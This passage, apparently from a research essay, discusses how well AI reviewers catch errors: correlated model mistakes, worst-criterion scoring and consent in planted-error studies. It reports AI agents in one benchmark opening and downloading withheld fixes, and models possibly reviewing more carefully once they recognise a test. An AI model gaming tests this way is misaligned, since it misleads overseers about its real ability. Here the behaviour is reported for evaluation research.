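If two reviewers each miss 20% of decisive errors ($q = 0.2$) and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, both miss about 10% of the errors, so together they catch about 90%. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing and they catch 80%.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. It is the average correlation between two models' mistakes. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine models provided as much information as

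$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas agreement among nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. People often disagree about these items too, and Kohli took the majority of 100 human answers as correct, so the correlation could be different for clear errors in code or arithmetic.

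Models make the same mistakes in other tests too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Pairing the two best models therefore probably helps less than their separate scores suggest.

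A majority vote discards an error that only one reviewer noticed, so error detection more often flags an item if any reviewer flags it. In Dong's test, one reading by an AI reviewer caught 10.7% of the 110 faulty programs. Eight independent readings at that rate would have caught about 60%, but the actual eight together caught 30%.

Adding models from two other families, for 20 readings in total, raised recall to 48.2%, but it also raised the share of correct programs flagged at least once to 36%. The calculation that gives 96% leaves out false alarms. In the example with 10,000 changes, two independent reviewers would find 9.6 errors on average but raise about 400 false alarms, and precision would fall from 4% to 2.4%.

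None of the 20 readings caught any of the other 57 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of the 57, the written task didn't specify the behavior that the hidden tests required, so these misses don't all reflect a weakness that the models share. Adding reviewers can't reliably catch an error if the task doesn't specify the correct behavior.

In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from three of four vendors reliably found the same five planted defects, and the fourth vendor's model found four of them. The researchers call this direct evidence against a shared blind spot in their test material. But because the models missed almost nothing, the test can't show whether they would miss the same hard errors.

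### Scoring by the worst error

A quality score that averages several criteria can hide a fatal defect. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) propose scoring AI-written contract clauses by their worst defect instead. They rate each clause on nine criteria, such as legal soundness, completeness and risk allocation, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to cause litigation). The clause's final score is the highest of the nine ratings:

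$$R_{\text{final}}(x) = \max_{d \in D} s_d(x)$$

Here $s_d(x)$ is the rating of clause $x$ on criterion $d$. Suppose a clause limiting liability is clear, complete and well organized but unenforceable, and it gets eight ratings of 1 and one of 5. The clause looks nearly ready to use if judged by its average of 1.4, but its final score is 5.

They applied the rule to clauses from four small models. By their published counts, 2,034 of 8,869 clauses (23%) scored 4 or 5, almost all of them 4. Another 36% scored 3, meaning ambiguous or risky.

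Taking the maximum also makes the score sensitive to false alarms. If each of the nine ratings had a 5% chance of being wrongly high, and these mistakes were independent, 37% of flawless clauses would get a high final score. Three language models produced the ratings, and people checked only about 10% of the clauses, so some of the 23% could be false alarms. The rule still misses a defect if all the raters overlook it.

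*KWBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, similarly uses a pass-or-fail gate. An answer that fails any mandatory requirement scores zero, and the others score between 0.40 and 1 depending on how many optional requirements they meet. This checks whether an answer is usable before grading how good it is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends the same order, after proving that any weighted average can rank a system that fails completely on a critical criterion above one that does not.

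### Leaked answers and recognizable tests

A reviewer that has seen the answers can get a high score without finding anything. This risk is greatest for historical errors, because their repairs are often public. In early runs of *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a test of long security tasks, AI agents had internet access. One agent opened the repair that the researchers had withheld, and another downloaded it. With this access, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of 137 Linux tasks. The researchers later changed the agents' permissions and the grading, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the leaks helped.

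A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. Most of the flaws in the test by Pinzger and colleagues became public in 2021 or 2022, before any of the models were trained. Pinzger and colleagues argue that the models were not simply remembering the repairs, because the models flagged so many repaired functions. Bugs from private code, like those in the Microsoft-led study, are a safer choice.

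A model may also recognize a test without having seen the answers. A short, self-contained program with a request to find the error doesn't look like ordinary work, and planting the error automatically can leave odd code behind. If the model then reviews more carefully than usual, its score will overstate how well it does in practice. Planting errors among real changes makes the test harder to recognize, but it involves people who may not have agreed to take part.

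### Consent in live projects

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent four patches to Linux kernel developers to test whether flawed changes would get through review. They used false names and did not ask the developers for consent. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board (2021) investigated after the experiment caused a public dispute. It found that one patch was valid because the researchers had misunderstood the code, and that developers had rejected the three invalid ones.

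The experiment upset the developers and provided only very weak evidence for the board's conclusion that the review process had "worked as intended". Reviewers rejected all three patches, but a process that missed 63% of such patches would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

The researchers began asking participants for consent in April 2021, eight months after sending the patches, and asked only for permission to identify their public emails as part of the study. They retracted their paper the day after they began asking. One maintainer had spent time teaching the supposed beginner how to correct a patch that the sender knew was bad.

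Developers also rechecked 435 changes connected with the university. They judged 349 correct, found 39 that still needed repair and 25 that someone had already repaired, and set aside the rest for other reasons. The computer science department wrote in a University of Minnesota statement (2021) that the researchers had submitted all their earlier patches in good faith. The developers therefore found far more accidental errors than the researchers had planted in their experiment.

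The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to disclose their research fully to the individual developers they study and get their explicit agreement. According to the guidelines, developers have agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but intentionally flawed ones are "not consented to".

People can agree to a test without knowing where the errors are. The volunteers in the code review experiments knew that they were in a study but not that the code contained errors, and airport security officers know that projected weapons will appear but not when. It is unclear whether the kernel project's requirement of full disclosure would allow either arrangement. A team that plants errors in its own live project with its developers' agreement also has to remove them all before release.
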